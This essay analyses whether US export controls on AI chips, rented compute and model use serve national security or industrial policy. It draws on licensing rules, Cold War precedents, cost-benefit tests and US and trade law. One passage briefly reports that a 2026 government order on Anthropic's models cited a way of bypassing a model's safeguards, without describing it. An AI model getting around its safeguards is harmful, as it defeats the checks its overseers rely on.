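# Judging whether controls on AI chips and model weights serve security or industrial policy

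## What the controls restrict and what the two purposes are

An export control requires a government licence before an item, software or technical knowledge goes to a foreign place or person. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to limit who can buy the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips. It has since extended them to renting those chips abroad and, for a few weeks in 2026, to using particular AI models. China is the main target, and officials give national security as the reason. The controls also shift sales from some firms to others, and a government can use them to raise revenue or win concessions in trade talks. People have therefore long argued over whether a given control is a security measure or industrial policy.

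### Chips, compute and weights

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in running an AI model. Firms install these chips by the thousand in data centres, first to train a model by adjusting it against large amounts of data, and then to run it for users. The computing power used for both jobs is usually called compute. According to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the US company Nvidia accounted for 67 per cent of the world's AI compute capacity at the end of 2025, and American firms together for 96 per cent. That concentration largely explains why Washington chose to control chips. China has plenty of data, engineers and factories, but compute is one of the few inputs to AI that is scarce and can be restricted through the supply chain.

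Training produces a set of learned numbers, the model weights. Whoever has the file of weights can run the model on suitable hardware without asking its developer. Most users of a commercial model never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet, and the developer's servers return the answers. A government that wants to keep an AI capability from a foreign buyer could therefore restrict four things: the shipment of chips, the rental of chips in someone else's data centre, the transfer of weights, and the use of a model as an online service. The US has issued rules or orders on all four.

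For chips, the rules need a number that separates the powerful from the ordinary. The main one is total processing performance (TPP): a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast and the product comes out the same, which is the point of multiplying by the bit length. (Nvidia's brochures often quote double these speeds, on the assumption that the chip can skip half of the numbers in a calculation. The official formula ignores that shortcut.)

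The first chip rule, in October 2022, applied to chips that scored 4,800 or more on this calculation and had fast connections to other chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that opened the Chinese market to the H200, sets a TPP ceiling of 21,000. TPP measures only peak arithmetic speed, so the rule also limits how quickly the chip can fetch data from its memory. Regulators can also add up TPP across a whole building. The November 2026 rule on rented computing has a threshold of 12 million (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), which is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

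### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses. It acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS tells exporters that five facts determine whether a shipment needs a licence: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

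Exporters identify an item by its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that describes the item and indicates its licensing requirements, as BIS explains in *What is an ECCN?*. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. The exporter finds the code, looks up the destination, and checks the buyer against government lists. The best known of these lists is the Entity List, which names foreign firms and people whose activities the US regards as contrary to its security or foreign policy.

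If the shipment needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each review the application and recommend a decision. The agencies escalate disagreements through a dispute procedure. BIS then approves the application, denies it or returns it without action, and after an approval it monitors whether the parties keep to the conditions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found this process looser in practice than on paper. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), officials from the other departments said BIS had removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or clashed with standard provisions. GAO also found that BIS overall grew from 403 funded positions to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while the division that reviews licences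 went from 217 to 218.

An export that requires a licence can still go ahead if officials approve it, and their decision depends largely on the review policy. A "presumption of denial" means an applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. When BIS let the H200 into China in January 2026, it kept the licence requirement and changed only the review policy, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, since firms seldom apply when they expect a refusal.

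Two further powers matter for AI. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. Without this rule, BIS would have little control over AI chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for specified exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and does not publish them.

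### CoCom and what replaced it

During the Cold War, the US coordinated its controls with allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from 1949 to 1994. According to *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks, 2023), CoCom was based on a gentlemen's understanding, not a treaty, among the NATO members (except Iceland), Japan and Australia. Any export of a controlled item to the communist bloc needed unanimous consent, so each member had a veto, and the US used its veto most often.

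CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much weaker. It began with 33 states, including Russia. Members report certain sales to one another but cannot block one another's exports. So when the US wanted to stop AI chips from reaching China in 2022, there was no body like CoCom to work through, and it acted alone at first. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes the new chip control as a unilateral measure that would be replaced if an international regime adopted its own.

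Security and sales were already hard to separate under CoCom. In *Computers for China*, Gong (2025) uses archives in several countries to trace computer sales to China between 1968 and 1980. In October 1968 the American delegation argued that no computer on the control list should go to China, because computers could improve nuclear warheads and missile accuracy. A month later the British delegate proposed looser rules for computers with civil uses. Britain was then paying about half of its private sector's research costs in a high-performance computing programme, and the industry needed markets.

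The Americans had commercial motives too. In April 1969 the State Department reported that bringing US restrictions down to the CoCom level would help American companies compete with European and Japanese ones for Chinese customers. CoCom members later approved one-time "exception exports" for civil purposes while competing for the orders, and Gong argues that this mixture of rivalry and cooperation gradually weakened the embargo. Governments can have commercial motives for relaxing controls as easily as for imposing them.

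### The measures from 2022 to 2026

In the table, "embargoed countries" are those under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.

| Date | Measure | What the government did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | First chip rule | Required a licence for advanced AI chips, and for computers containing them, going to China, with a presumption of denial; also restricted chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023, in force 17 November 2023 | Revision | Redrew the chip limits around TPP and extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in embargoed countries or Macau, wherever they operate |
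| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Set up worldwide licensing of AI chips in tiers and the first control on model weights; announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
| April to July 2025 | H20 ban and reversal | Told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to fit the 2023 limits; said in July that it would grant licences |
| 8 December 2025 to 15 January 2026 | H200 opening | Announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, then moved such chips to case-by-case review |
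| 12 to 30 June 2026 | Order on Anthropic's models | Barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models of the US developer Anthropic; lifted the restriction 18 days later |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote access rule | Required a licence for chips used in data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of compute to companies from embargoed countries or Macau; formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule |

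The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a long-term but uneven expansion of the controls and describes the confusion that followed the Diffusion Rule. For eighteen months the rule stayed on the books while BIS declined to enforce it, and companies could not be sure which of the older requirements it had restated still applied. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS had to confirm on 31 May 2026 that one of them, the 2023 requirement covering the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, still applied.

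The same administration loosened some controls (the H20 reversal and the H200 opening) and issued both the November rule and the June 2026 order, whose breadth Just Security called unprecedented. This makes "the chip controls" hard to classify as a whole, so each measure, and sometimes each condition within it, needs to be judged separately.

### Two purposes in one measure

A security rationale is the claim that a control stops others from gaining a specified military, intelligence, cyber or weapons capability, or delays them. Industrial policy is government action meant to favour some or all of a country's own firms or industries. A security rationale is a claim about the world that evidence can support or undermine, whereas industrial policy is defined by its purpose. A control can therefore have both a sound security rationale and a protectionist purpose. It can also have neither, if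 officials keep it mainly to trade away or to raise money. Raising money was part of the H200 opening. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to China in exchange for a payment to the US government.

One condition of the January 2026 rule can serve both security and industrial policy. BIS capped total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If Nvidia had delivered 100,000 H200s to American customers, it could send at most 50,000 to China. The cap keeps China's lawful purchases of that chip below the American total, which is a security aim if the chips confer military advantage. It also puts American buyers ahead of Chinese ones for a scarce product, which benefits American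 industry whether or not the chips have any military value. *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that analysts had already worried that Chinese orders would take up manufacturing capacity and leave American customers with less computing power.

AI firms supply armed forces and intelligence agencies, so a country's AI industry adds to its military strength. Someone could therefore object that whatever helps the industry helps security, which would make the distinction between the two purposes empty. BIS came close to this view when it justified the H200 rule by "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". But without a limit, this argument would make every subsidy and export promotion scheme a security measure, and the word "security" would no longer help anyone tell a good control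 from a bad one. The definition of a security rationale therefore requires a specified capability, such as "a Chinese military command system that plans strikes faster", and "American leadership" is too general to qualify.

### Intent, design and effect

People arguing over what a control is "really" for usually conflate what officials intended, how they designed the measure, and what it does. These can differ widely, as the H200 opening shows.

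The president said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, spoke in a single statement of both protecting national security and strengthening American technology. The policy's design is public and consists of a cap, performance ceilings, and checks on the chips and their buyers. By 24 February 2026, Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China under the new policy, according to the enforcement official quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The policy had therefore not yet produced the sales revenue its defenders promised or the extra Chinese compute its critics feared.

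Of the three, intent is the hardest to observe, partly because officials gain by calling a measure a security measure. BIS exempted the H200 rule from President Trump's deregulation order on the ground that its "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". Outsiders also often infer a regulator's motives from the objections it received and how it answered them, but for export controls that record tends to become available late or not at all. ECRA frees BIS from the ordinary duty to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect. In October 2022, BIS cited urgency when it skipped a procedure that would have included a comment period.

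Readers also can't tell from a rule's stated purpose, even if it is sincere, whether the rule tightens or relaxes controls. In 2022 BIS restricted chips to limit China's military modernisation, intelligence gathering and surveillance. In 2026 it relaxed the rules for a chip with more than three times the processing performance that had triggered the 2022 rule, and cited the need to maintain American technological superiority.

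A rule may also have no single intention behind it, because several people and agencies can shape it. The mission of BIS is to advance "national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives", so even an official who follows it faithfully has more than one aim. BIS also may not have written the rule. When BIS (2026) announced the remote access rule, it stated that the National Security Council (the president's security staff) and the Treasury had ordered and written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

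A government can keep even its reasons for a control secret. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood the concern to be a way of bypassing the model's safeguards, and it considered the example it had seen minor. Some observers suspected instead that the government was singling the company out, because the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. The public facts were consistent with either explanation, and remained so when the Commerce Department lifted the restriction at the end of June, as DW reported.

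Intent is still worth knowing, mainly for prediction. Officials who hold a control as a bargaining counter will give it up when the price is right, whatever has happened to the threat. But it makes a poor starting point, and a bad motive does not make a control useless any more than a good one makes it work. It is safer to begin with what anyone can check. The Institute for Security and Technology did so in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), where it compared recent chip rules with the government's own stated objectives and left motives aside. For a given control, the checks go in this order, because the later ones need the answers to the earlier ones:

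1. Which capability, in whose hands, do officials claim that the control will prevent or delay?
2. What does the law require them to show, and does it accept the reason they give?
3. Which firms gain from the control, and which lose?
4. Do the conditions attached to licences fit the claimed threat, or do they fit some other aim better?
5. How much delay does the control cause?
6. Is the target building its own substitutes, and would it have done so anyway?
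7. How fast does the control weaken as chips improve, smugglers adapt and buyers turn to rented computing?

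## Stating the security claim so that it can be tested

A security rationale must name a capability, but to be testable it must also identify a harm that a named government or group would need that capability to cause, the input that the capability requires, and the delay that would result from denying that input.

In the earlier example of a Chinese military command system that plans strikes faster, the harm might be that Chinese missiles hit American ships before they can leave port. The capability is turning satellite images into a list of targets within minutes, and the input is some number of AI chips to train and run the system. The last link is how much later the system would enter service without those chips.

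Each link calls for different evidence. Naval planners can judge whether a few minutes matter to a ship in port, while engineers can estimate how many chips the system needs. The claim also needs all four links to hold. If each is 80 per cent likely to hold, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. The claim would then be more likely false than true, even though each link is likely to hold.

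### Milling machines, propellers and submarines

In the 1980s, American officials made a claim of this kind about a violation of the CoCom embargo, saying that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had helped the Soviet navy hide its submarines.

A submarine's propeller makes noise when its blades cause pressure changes in the water and when they cut through the hull's wake (Wrubel, 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines by these sounds, and an American spy ring told Moscow that it did. More precisely shaped blades are quieter, but cutting them takes a milling machine that can move along many axes, or directions, at once. CoCom members were not supposed to sell machines with three or more independent axes to the Soviet bloc.

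Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, sold the Soviets four machines with nine axes. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled them. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the machines cost $17.4 million in total, were two storeys high and could shape propellers 30 feet across. The companies told their governments that the machines had only two axes and would go to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Lawyers hired by Toshiba later concluded that Toshiba Machine's top management had knowingly authorised the sale, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

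Each part of this claim was specific. The harm was that Soviet submarines could escape detection, the capability was quieter propellers, and the input was the milling machines. For the delay, Wrubel cites a Pentagon official's estimate that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development.

The dates matter because a machine could only have quietened submarines built after it arrived. The chronology below draws on Wrubel, King's College London and *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's personal account of the affair.

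| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1980 | A Soviet trade organisation looks for propeller-milling machines in Japan |
| 1981 | The companies sign contracts for the four nine-axis machines |
| April 1983 | Toshiba Machine makes a second sale: four five-axis machines for $10.7 million |
| December 1983 | Two of the nine-axis machines are in place in Leningrad |
| Late 1984 | All four five-axis machines are working |
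| 1985 or 1986 | Western intelligence agencies learn of the sales |
| April 1987 | The American press reports them |
| August 1988 | The US Congress passes trade sanctions against the companies |

Other accounts give different dates. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, writes that the affair came to light in 1982, which is at least three years too early and before any of the machines was in place. The Los Angeles Times, in *Toshiba: Soviets Already Had Technology*, dated the $17 million transaction to 1983 and 1984, probably using the delivery dates, not the contract dates.

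The chronology weakens the claim somewhat. The Victor III, a Soviet attack submarine that entered service in 1978, was already quieter than the US Navy had expected, so Soviet engineers had found other ways to cut noise before the machines arrived. By June 1987, according to a report that Wrubel cites, American officials had come to believe that the five-axis machines made the submarine propellers and the nine-axis ones made propellers for aircraft carriers. If so, the harm came from the $10.7 million sale, not the better-known $17 million one. Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had French equipment. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was true, denying the Soviets the Japanese machines would have delayed them less than the Pentagon thought.

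People could find these weaknesses only because the claim was specific. If officials had just said that the sale strengthened Soviet industry, nobody could have checked that claim against the number of axes or the date a submarine entered service.

### Weighing the harm against the cost

Even a sound chain does not show that a control is worthwhile. Merton, a US diplomat, takes the missing step from the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling. In 1958 Schelling described the aim of export controls as reducing another country's military strength by enough to justify whatever the controls cost the country that imposes them. He counted any loss of that country's own military strength among the costs. As an inequality:

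value of the rival's lost military strength > economic cost to oneself + value of one's own lost military strength

This test differs from asking which side loses more money, although Merton describes it as making sure that the adversary bears the heavier cost. A control could cost China $10 billion and the United States $1 billion and still fail, if the Chinese armed forces were no weaker afterwards. Comparing losses puzzled economists at the time of Schelling's *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967), which begins with a colleague who could not see the logic of weighing one's own costs against the enemy's.

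In the Toshiba case, the $17 million sale is most often compared with a figure of $30 billion, about 1,700 times as much, but the sources disagree about what that figure measures. Wrubel gives it as the top of a Pentagon official's estimate, $25 to $30 billion, of what the US would have to spend on anti-submarine warfare over the next fifteen to twenty years. Merton calls it the size of the sanctions on Toshiba, then treats it as an estimate of the damage, based mainly on an exaggerated claim that the US would need to replace its whole nuclear submarine fleet. King's College London reports allegations ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Pentagon also had an interest in a high figure. According to *The Toshiba Case*, many in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for sharp increases in submarine funding.

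Still, the conclusion holds without the $30 billion figure. Refusing the sale would have cost at most $17.4 million in lost revenue. The lowest estimate of the damage is $1 billion, so refusal would have been worth it even if the machines had caused only a fiftieth of that, or $20 million.

The calculation changes for the whole system of controls. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 estimate by the National Academy of Sciences that controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. Over fifteen years that comes to about $140 billion, far more than the $30 billion. The system covered many items besides milling machines, so its cost should be compared with all the harm it prevented, which nobody knew. The Toshiba case alone can't justify broad controls, because it leaves out most of their costs and benefits.

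Schelling's last term, the military strength that a country loses through its own controls, is easy to forget. On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements and for magnets. Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy and is a critic of the chip controls, treats this as retaliation for them in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. He points out that all US missile guidance systems contain rare earth magnets. China acted two days after Washington had announced sweeping tariffs, so the chip controls were probably only part of the reason. Any resulting shortage of missile parts belongs in Schelling's last term to the extent that the chip controls led to China's decision. Triolo also complains that the US government did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls, which would mean that officials never applied Schelling's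 test to them.

### Three premises about computers

Computers have many uses, unlike milling machines that can shape a 30-foot propeller, so it is much harder to estimate how much military strength a rival loses without computers. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, list weapons design alongside weather analysis, car crash simulation and drug design.

The Clinton administration decided in 1993 to reassess its computer controls periodically, and from this came two studies of when such controls make sense. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, set up the framework, and the government drew on their work for its thresholds. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, applied it again. They named three premises that must hold if the controls are to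 work:

- Need: some problems of great importance to national security require such computers, and without them a country could solve those problems badly or not at all.
- Ability: some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue these applications or similar ones.
- Controllability: the computers have features that allow effective control.

To justify controls on security grounds, a single application has to be extremely important, likely to be within a rival's reach, and dependent on a level of computing that governments can still control. In 1998 Goodman, Wolcott and Homer found plenty of applications with some bearing on security, but found it increasingly hard to identify any that met all three conditions. They concluded that hardware controls remained viable but were much weaker than before.

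The government had left much of the first premise unexamined. GAO reported in the same year that, except for nuclear weapons, the executive branch had not identified how particular countries might use the computers for defence, or what performance those uses would require. Without a performance figure, officials can't tell which computers to deny those countries.

A country can own a machine but lack the ability to get much from it. Merton cites a 1975 survey in which 85 per cent of Soviet design offices were still copying designs by hand with tracing paper, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. In the late 1990s a Select Committee of the US House of Representatives judged that China was using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but that it also needed application software, weapons test data, the skill to integrate systems, and factories with good quality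 control to realise the computers' full potential.

How easily hardware can be controlled depends on fairly mundane facts about it. Goodman, Levin and colleagues considered ordinary microprocessors hard to control because manufacturers made them in volumes of 100,000 or more, suppliers outside CoCom sold them, and tens or hundreds fitted into a suitcase. Users also replaced broken ones, so they didn't need the maker for repairs. Custom parts and the system software of large machines were easier to control. One manufacturer had spent hundreds of person-years on such software, and the hardware was almost useless without it.

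### Training a model and running it

The premises lead to different conclusions for training a model on AI chips and for running it at scale (inference). According to Triolo, the October 2022 rule was aimed at chips for training the most advanced models. Officials later realised that the weaker H20 was very good for inference, and restricted it in April 2025. That restriction rested on a new security claim, which evidence for the earlier claim about training does not automatically support.

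Whether the need premise holds for training depends heavily on the application. A small model that recognises vehicles in drone footage takes little compute to train, so denying a rival top chips would hardly hinder its development. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software may take a great deal. Each model also has to be trained only once, and a rival who obtains the weights can skip the training.

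Larger operations need more chips to run a model. Suppose one copy of a model occupies eight chips. A military staff that runs ten copies to help plan strikes needs 80 chips, whereas an intelligence agency that runs 10,000 copies to probe foreign networks needs 80,000. Export controls are unlikely to keep a large country from getting 80 chips, but they might well keep it from having 80,000 to spare. So a claim about inference should state how many copies the harm requires, or at least the order of magnitude.

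China can clearly train advanced models. Triolo points to their steady release by Chinese laboratories, and notes that DeepSeek had only 139 engineers and researchers when it released its R1 model. This is a difficulty for the controls, because it implies that the laboratories either had enough chips despite the restrictions or needed fewer than officials assumed. Supporters of the controls can answer that with more chips these models would have been better or come earlier, but then the argument is about how long the controls delay China.

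It is less clear whether the Chinese armed forces can make good use of such models. Triolo writes that there is no evidence of any military using an advanced generative model in a way that would give it a new and decisive capability. That deserves only a little weight, because armed forces rarely publish their best methods and the technology is changing quickly. The House committee's list from the 1990s suggests better evidence to look for, such as contracts to connect models to military communications or tests with realistic data.

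Some features of AI chips make them harder to control, and others make them easier. They are small and mass-produced, like the microprocessors that Goodman, Levin and colleagues thought hard to control, but unlike those microprocessors they have few suppliers. Training the largest models also requires thousands of chips with fast connections between them, usually in one place, and such a cluster is hard to hide. Inference is easier to spread over several sites and to run on weaker chips, since separate copies of a model can work independently.

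Training is therefore easier to restrict than inference, but it is further from any particular harm, because a bank or an army may use the new model. The security claims most likely to satisfy all three premises are about operations that need very many copies of a model running at once, such as cyber attacks on thousands of targets.

### Keeping the largest possible lead

These claims are all narrow, because each names a weapon, a kind of attack or a military function. A broad claim is that a country must stay ahead in the technology as a whole. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, made the best-known statement of this claim at a technology summit on 16 September 2022 (Boston Global Forum, 2022). The US had previously followed a "sliding scale", letting China buy better technology as the frontier advanced, so long as the US stayed some distance ahead. Sullivan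 said this was no longer enough for advanced chips, and that the US should keep as large a lead as possible.

Sullivan is also associated with the phrase "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government should select a few critical technologies and guard them strictly. Triolo thinks the two ideas conflict. Officials counted chips, chipmaking equipment, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology as major security concerns, and the yard soon included whole supply chains. He also thinks they never settled what "advanced" meant. The October 2022 rule treated 16- and 14-nanometre logic chips as advanced, although leading manufacturers had already moved on to 7 and 5 nanometres (smaller numbers indicate newer processes).

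The broad claim has a serious case behind it. AI is a general-purpose technology, like computing before it, and such technologies contribute to military power in many ways that planners can't list in advance. In the 1950s few people could have named all the uses that armed forces would find for computers, and a government that waited for a complete list would have acted too late. Chips also stay useful for years, so selling one today supplies capabilities that don't exist yet. According to the editor's note to Triolo's essay, supporters of tighter controls argue similarly that advanced compute could shape future military balances, so limiting access is prudent even when it is costly. Some go further and expect that whichever country first builds superintelligent AI will gain a decisive military advantage. If that is even moderately likely, a short lead could matter a great deal.

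The idea has a long history. Merton notes that under the 1949 Export Control Act, officials gave priority to restricting goods with clear military uses, but also restricted civilian goods that could indirectly strengthen an adversary's armed forces by strengthening its industry.

This reasoning, like the appeal to "American leadership", has no obvious limit. Cars and medicines also help a country pay for a larger army, so any commercial advantage would count as a security matter. Seeking a lead "as large as possible" also doesn't fit Schelling's inequality, because it sets no point at which a further gain stops being worth the cost. It is also hard to say what would count against the claim, since China falling behind can be read as evidence that the controls work, and China catching up as a reason to tighten them.

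Sullivan's other statements closely link security and industrial policy. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (Sullivan, 2024), he listed geopolitical competition and a weakened American industrial base among the problems that a single economic programme was meant to address. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay after he left office, he argued that China's own theory of power rests on production, scale and control of critical inputs. If he is right, industrial strength is a large part of national power, and a government can sincerely pursue both aims with one policy. That gives an outsider even more reason to ask for evidence of the security benefit, because the industrial motive alone would be enough to explain the policy.

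Defenders of the broad claim can reply that it is general but still has limits. Compute has a shorter and better-documented route to military use than cars or medicines do, since governments have for decades used powerful computers to design nuclear weapons and break codes. The risk can also be real even when future uses are uncertain, just as people insure their houses against fire without knowing how one would start.

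This reply works, but it requires its defenders to be more specific than they usually are. Someone who buys insurance still asks about the premium and what the policy covers. A defender of a broad control should likewise be able to name the lead that matters (in total compute, say, or in the performance of the best models), the military functions that depend on it, and the cost at which the control would stop being worthwhile. They should also say in advance what would change their mind, such as evidence that Chinese military systems keep pace with American ones although China has far less compute. On these terms, the broad claim gives some support to controls on very large concentrations of AI chips. It gives much less to controls on older chips or green technology, where the route to a military capability is longer and mostly unspecified.

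## What US export law and trade law accept as a security reason

American officials do not have to make a detailed security claim before they impose a control. The export control statute lists broad purposes, some of them industrial, and courts can rarely review whether a control serves any of them. International trade law accepts fewer reasons and has a procedure for testing them, but a government that loses a case can avoid the consequences.

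### From short supply to technological leadership

The Export Control Act of 1949 allowed the government to restrict exports for three reasons: to prevent a drain of scarce materials from the domestic economy, to further foreign policy, and to guard national security. The first reason, usually called short supply, was openly economic, so officials could keep scarce metal for American factories without calling it a security measure. In 1962 Congress widened the security reason by telling officials to refuse exports that would add significantly to a hostile country's military or economic potential. Nearly any useful import adds to a country's economic potential, so this wording left few exports outside the security reason.

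The Export Administration Act of 1969 returned to the criterion of military potential and declared a policy of favouring more trade. It also addressed foreign availability, meaning whether the target can get a comparable item from suppliers outside the control. If officials required a licence for such an item on security grounds, they had to give Congress their reasons. Under the 1979 act that succeeded it, officials had to drop the licence requirement where foreign supplies were large and good enough to make a control ineffective, unless the president found that dropping it would harm national security. The president also had to consider the effect on American competitiveness before imposing a control for foreign policy reasons.

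Except in their provisions on short supply, these acts treated the interests of American industry mainly as a reason not to control an export. ECRA, which replaced most of the 1979 act in 2018, also makes those interests part of national security.

ECRA's policy statement begins narrowly. Officials should use controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as necessary for two purposes: to restrict items that "would make a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of American security, and to significantly further foreign policy or meet international obligations. This wording is fairly close to Schelling's test because it covers both a military harm and an economic cost.

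Later paragraphs are broader. Controls are meant, among other purposes, to preserve American military superiority and "strengthen the United States defense industrial base". Under the next paragraph, national security requires the US to "maintain its leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors", which in turn requires American firms to be competitive in global markets. Officials must keep evaluating how controls affect that leadership and avoid harming it.

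Both sides of the chip debate can cite that paragraph. Supporters of selling H200s to China can argue that lost sales weaken Nvidia and therefore American leadership. Opponents can argue that leadership is relative, so the US keeps it by holding China back. The text better supports selling, because the paragraph ends with an instruction to avoid damaging American leadership and does not itself make leadership a purpose of control. But the defence industrial base is on the list of purposes, and for a product like AI chips it is hard to separate from industry in general.

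ECRA also requires officials to refuse a licence for an export that would significantly harm the industrial base. Such harm includes a fall in the supply of an item that the Pentagon is likely to buy, or in the employment of Americans whose skills are needed to make it. An official could therefore refuse to license a shipment of AI chips because American defence contractors were waiting for the same chips, without making any finding about how the foreign buyer would use them. ECRA no longer lists preventing short supply as a general purpose of export controls, but this provision lets officials reach a similar result on defence grounds.

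ECRA's policy statement is weaker on foreign availability than the 1979 act. It describes unilateral controls on widely available items as generally less effective and advises officials to use them only to protect specific interests. This guidance is sensible, but it does not require anyone to lift a control that has stopped working.

### What a court can ask

A company that thinks a federal agency has misused its powers can ordinarily sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a court will ask whether the agency had evidence for its decision and gave adequate reasons. ECRA exempts export controls from this review.

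*Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how little room companies have to challenge BIS decisions in court. BIS had put a Chinese spinning company on the Entity List over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights abuses, and asked for an order suspending its own. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company could not seek review under the Administrative Procedure Act. It could argue only that BIS had exceeded its powers by violating a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. The company failed because ECRA's purposes include foreign policy, which covers the protection of human rights.

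Exporters can still bring constitutional claims, but they cannot challenge the underlying security judgement, even when they face prison. In *United States v. Mandel* (1990), a case under the 1979 act, another appeals court refused to let criminal defendants contest the Commerce Secretary's decision to put their goods on the control list.

Courts can review a security rationale when the statute allows it. In March 2021 a district court blocked the Defense Department from barring American investment in Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that the department had labelled a military company. The department had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in AI and fast mobile networks and on an award that its founder had received from the Chinese state, and the judge found this evidence inadequate. The department had acted under a statute that lacks ECRA's exemption. If BIS had restricted exports to Xiaomi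 on the same evidence, the company would probably have had no way to contest the restriction.

The exemption would also make it harder to challenge the H200 payment and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, although each raises further legal questions.

So a control's survival in an American court is very weak evidence that it serves security. The judges will usually not have looked.

### The security exception in trade law

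The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law. Article I requires a government that gives one country's trade an advantage to give every other member the same advantage. Article XI forbids most export restrictions other than taxes and duties, including those imposed through export licences. Security controls appear to breach both articles, so their legality depends mainly on the security exception in Article XXI.

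Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, set out its wording and history. Paragraph (a) allows a government to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) allows it to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in three situations:

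- The action relates to nuclear materials.
- The action relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
- The government takes the action "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Most of the difficulty with the security exception comes from the words "which it considers". If they apply to the whole paragraph, the exception is self-judging, meaning that a government can end a case just by invoking it. The US has long taken roughly this view, although some of its own negotiators saw the danger of a broad exception in the 1940s. When a War Department official proposed the phrase "directly or indirectly", others in the delegation objected that some countries would surely abuse it, and they voted it down. The phrase returned as a compromise after Australia asked for an exception covering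 long-term defence plans and the Canadian delegate complained that such plans "may include almost anything".

An early dispute seemed to support the American view. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that US export licensing favoured western Europe over the east. Its delegate warned that "practically everything may be a possible element of war potential". The Americans replied that they judged each application by the product, the stated use and the buyer. One application was for ball bearings supposedly meant for farm machinery, but experts had concluded from their size and precision that they were for aircraft or other military equipment. GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that the members hardly discussed whether the controls would have been lawful without the security exception.

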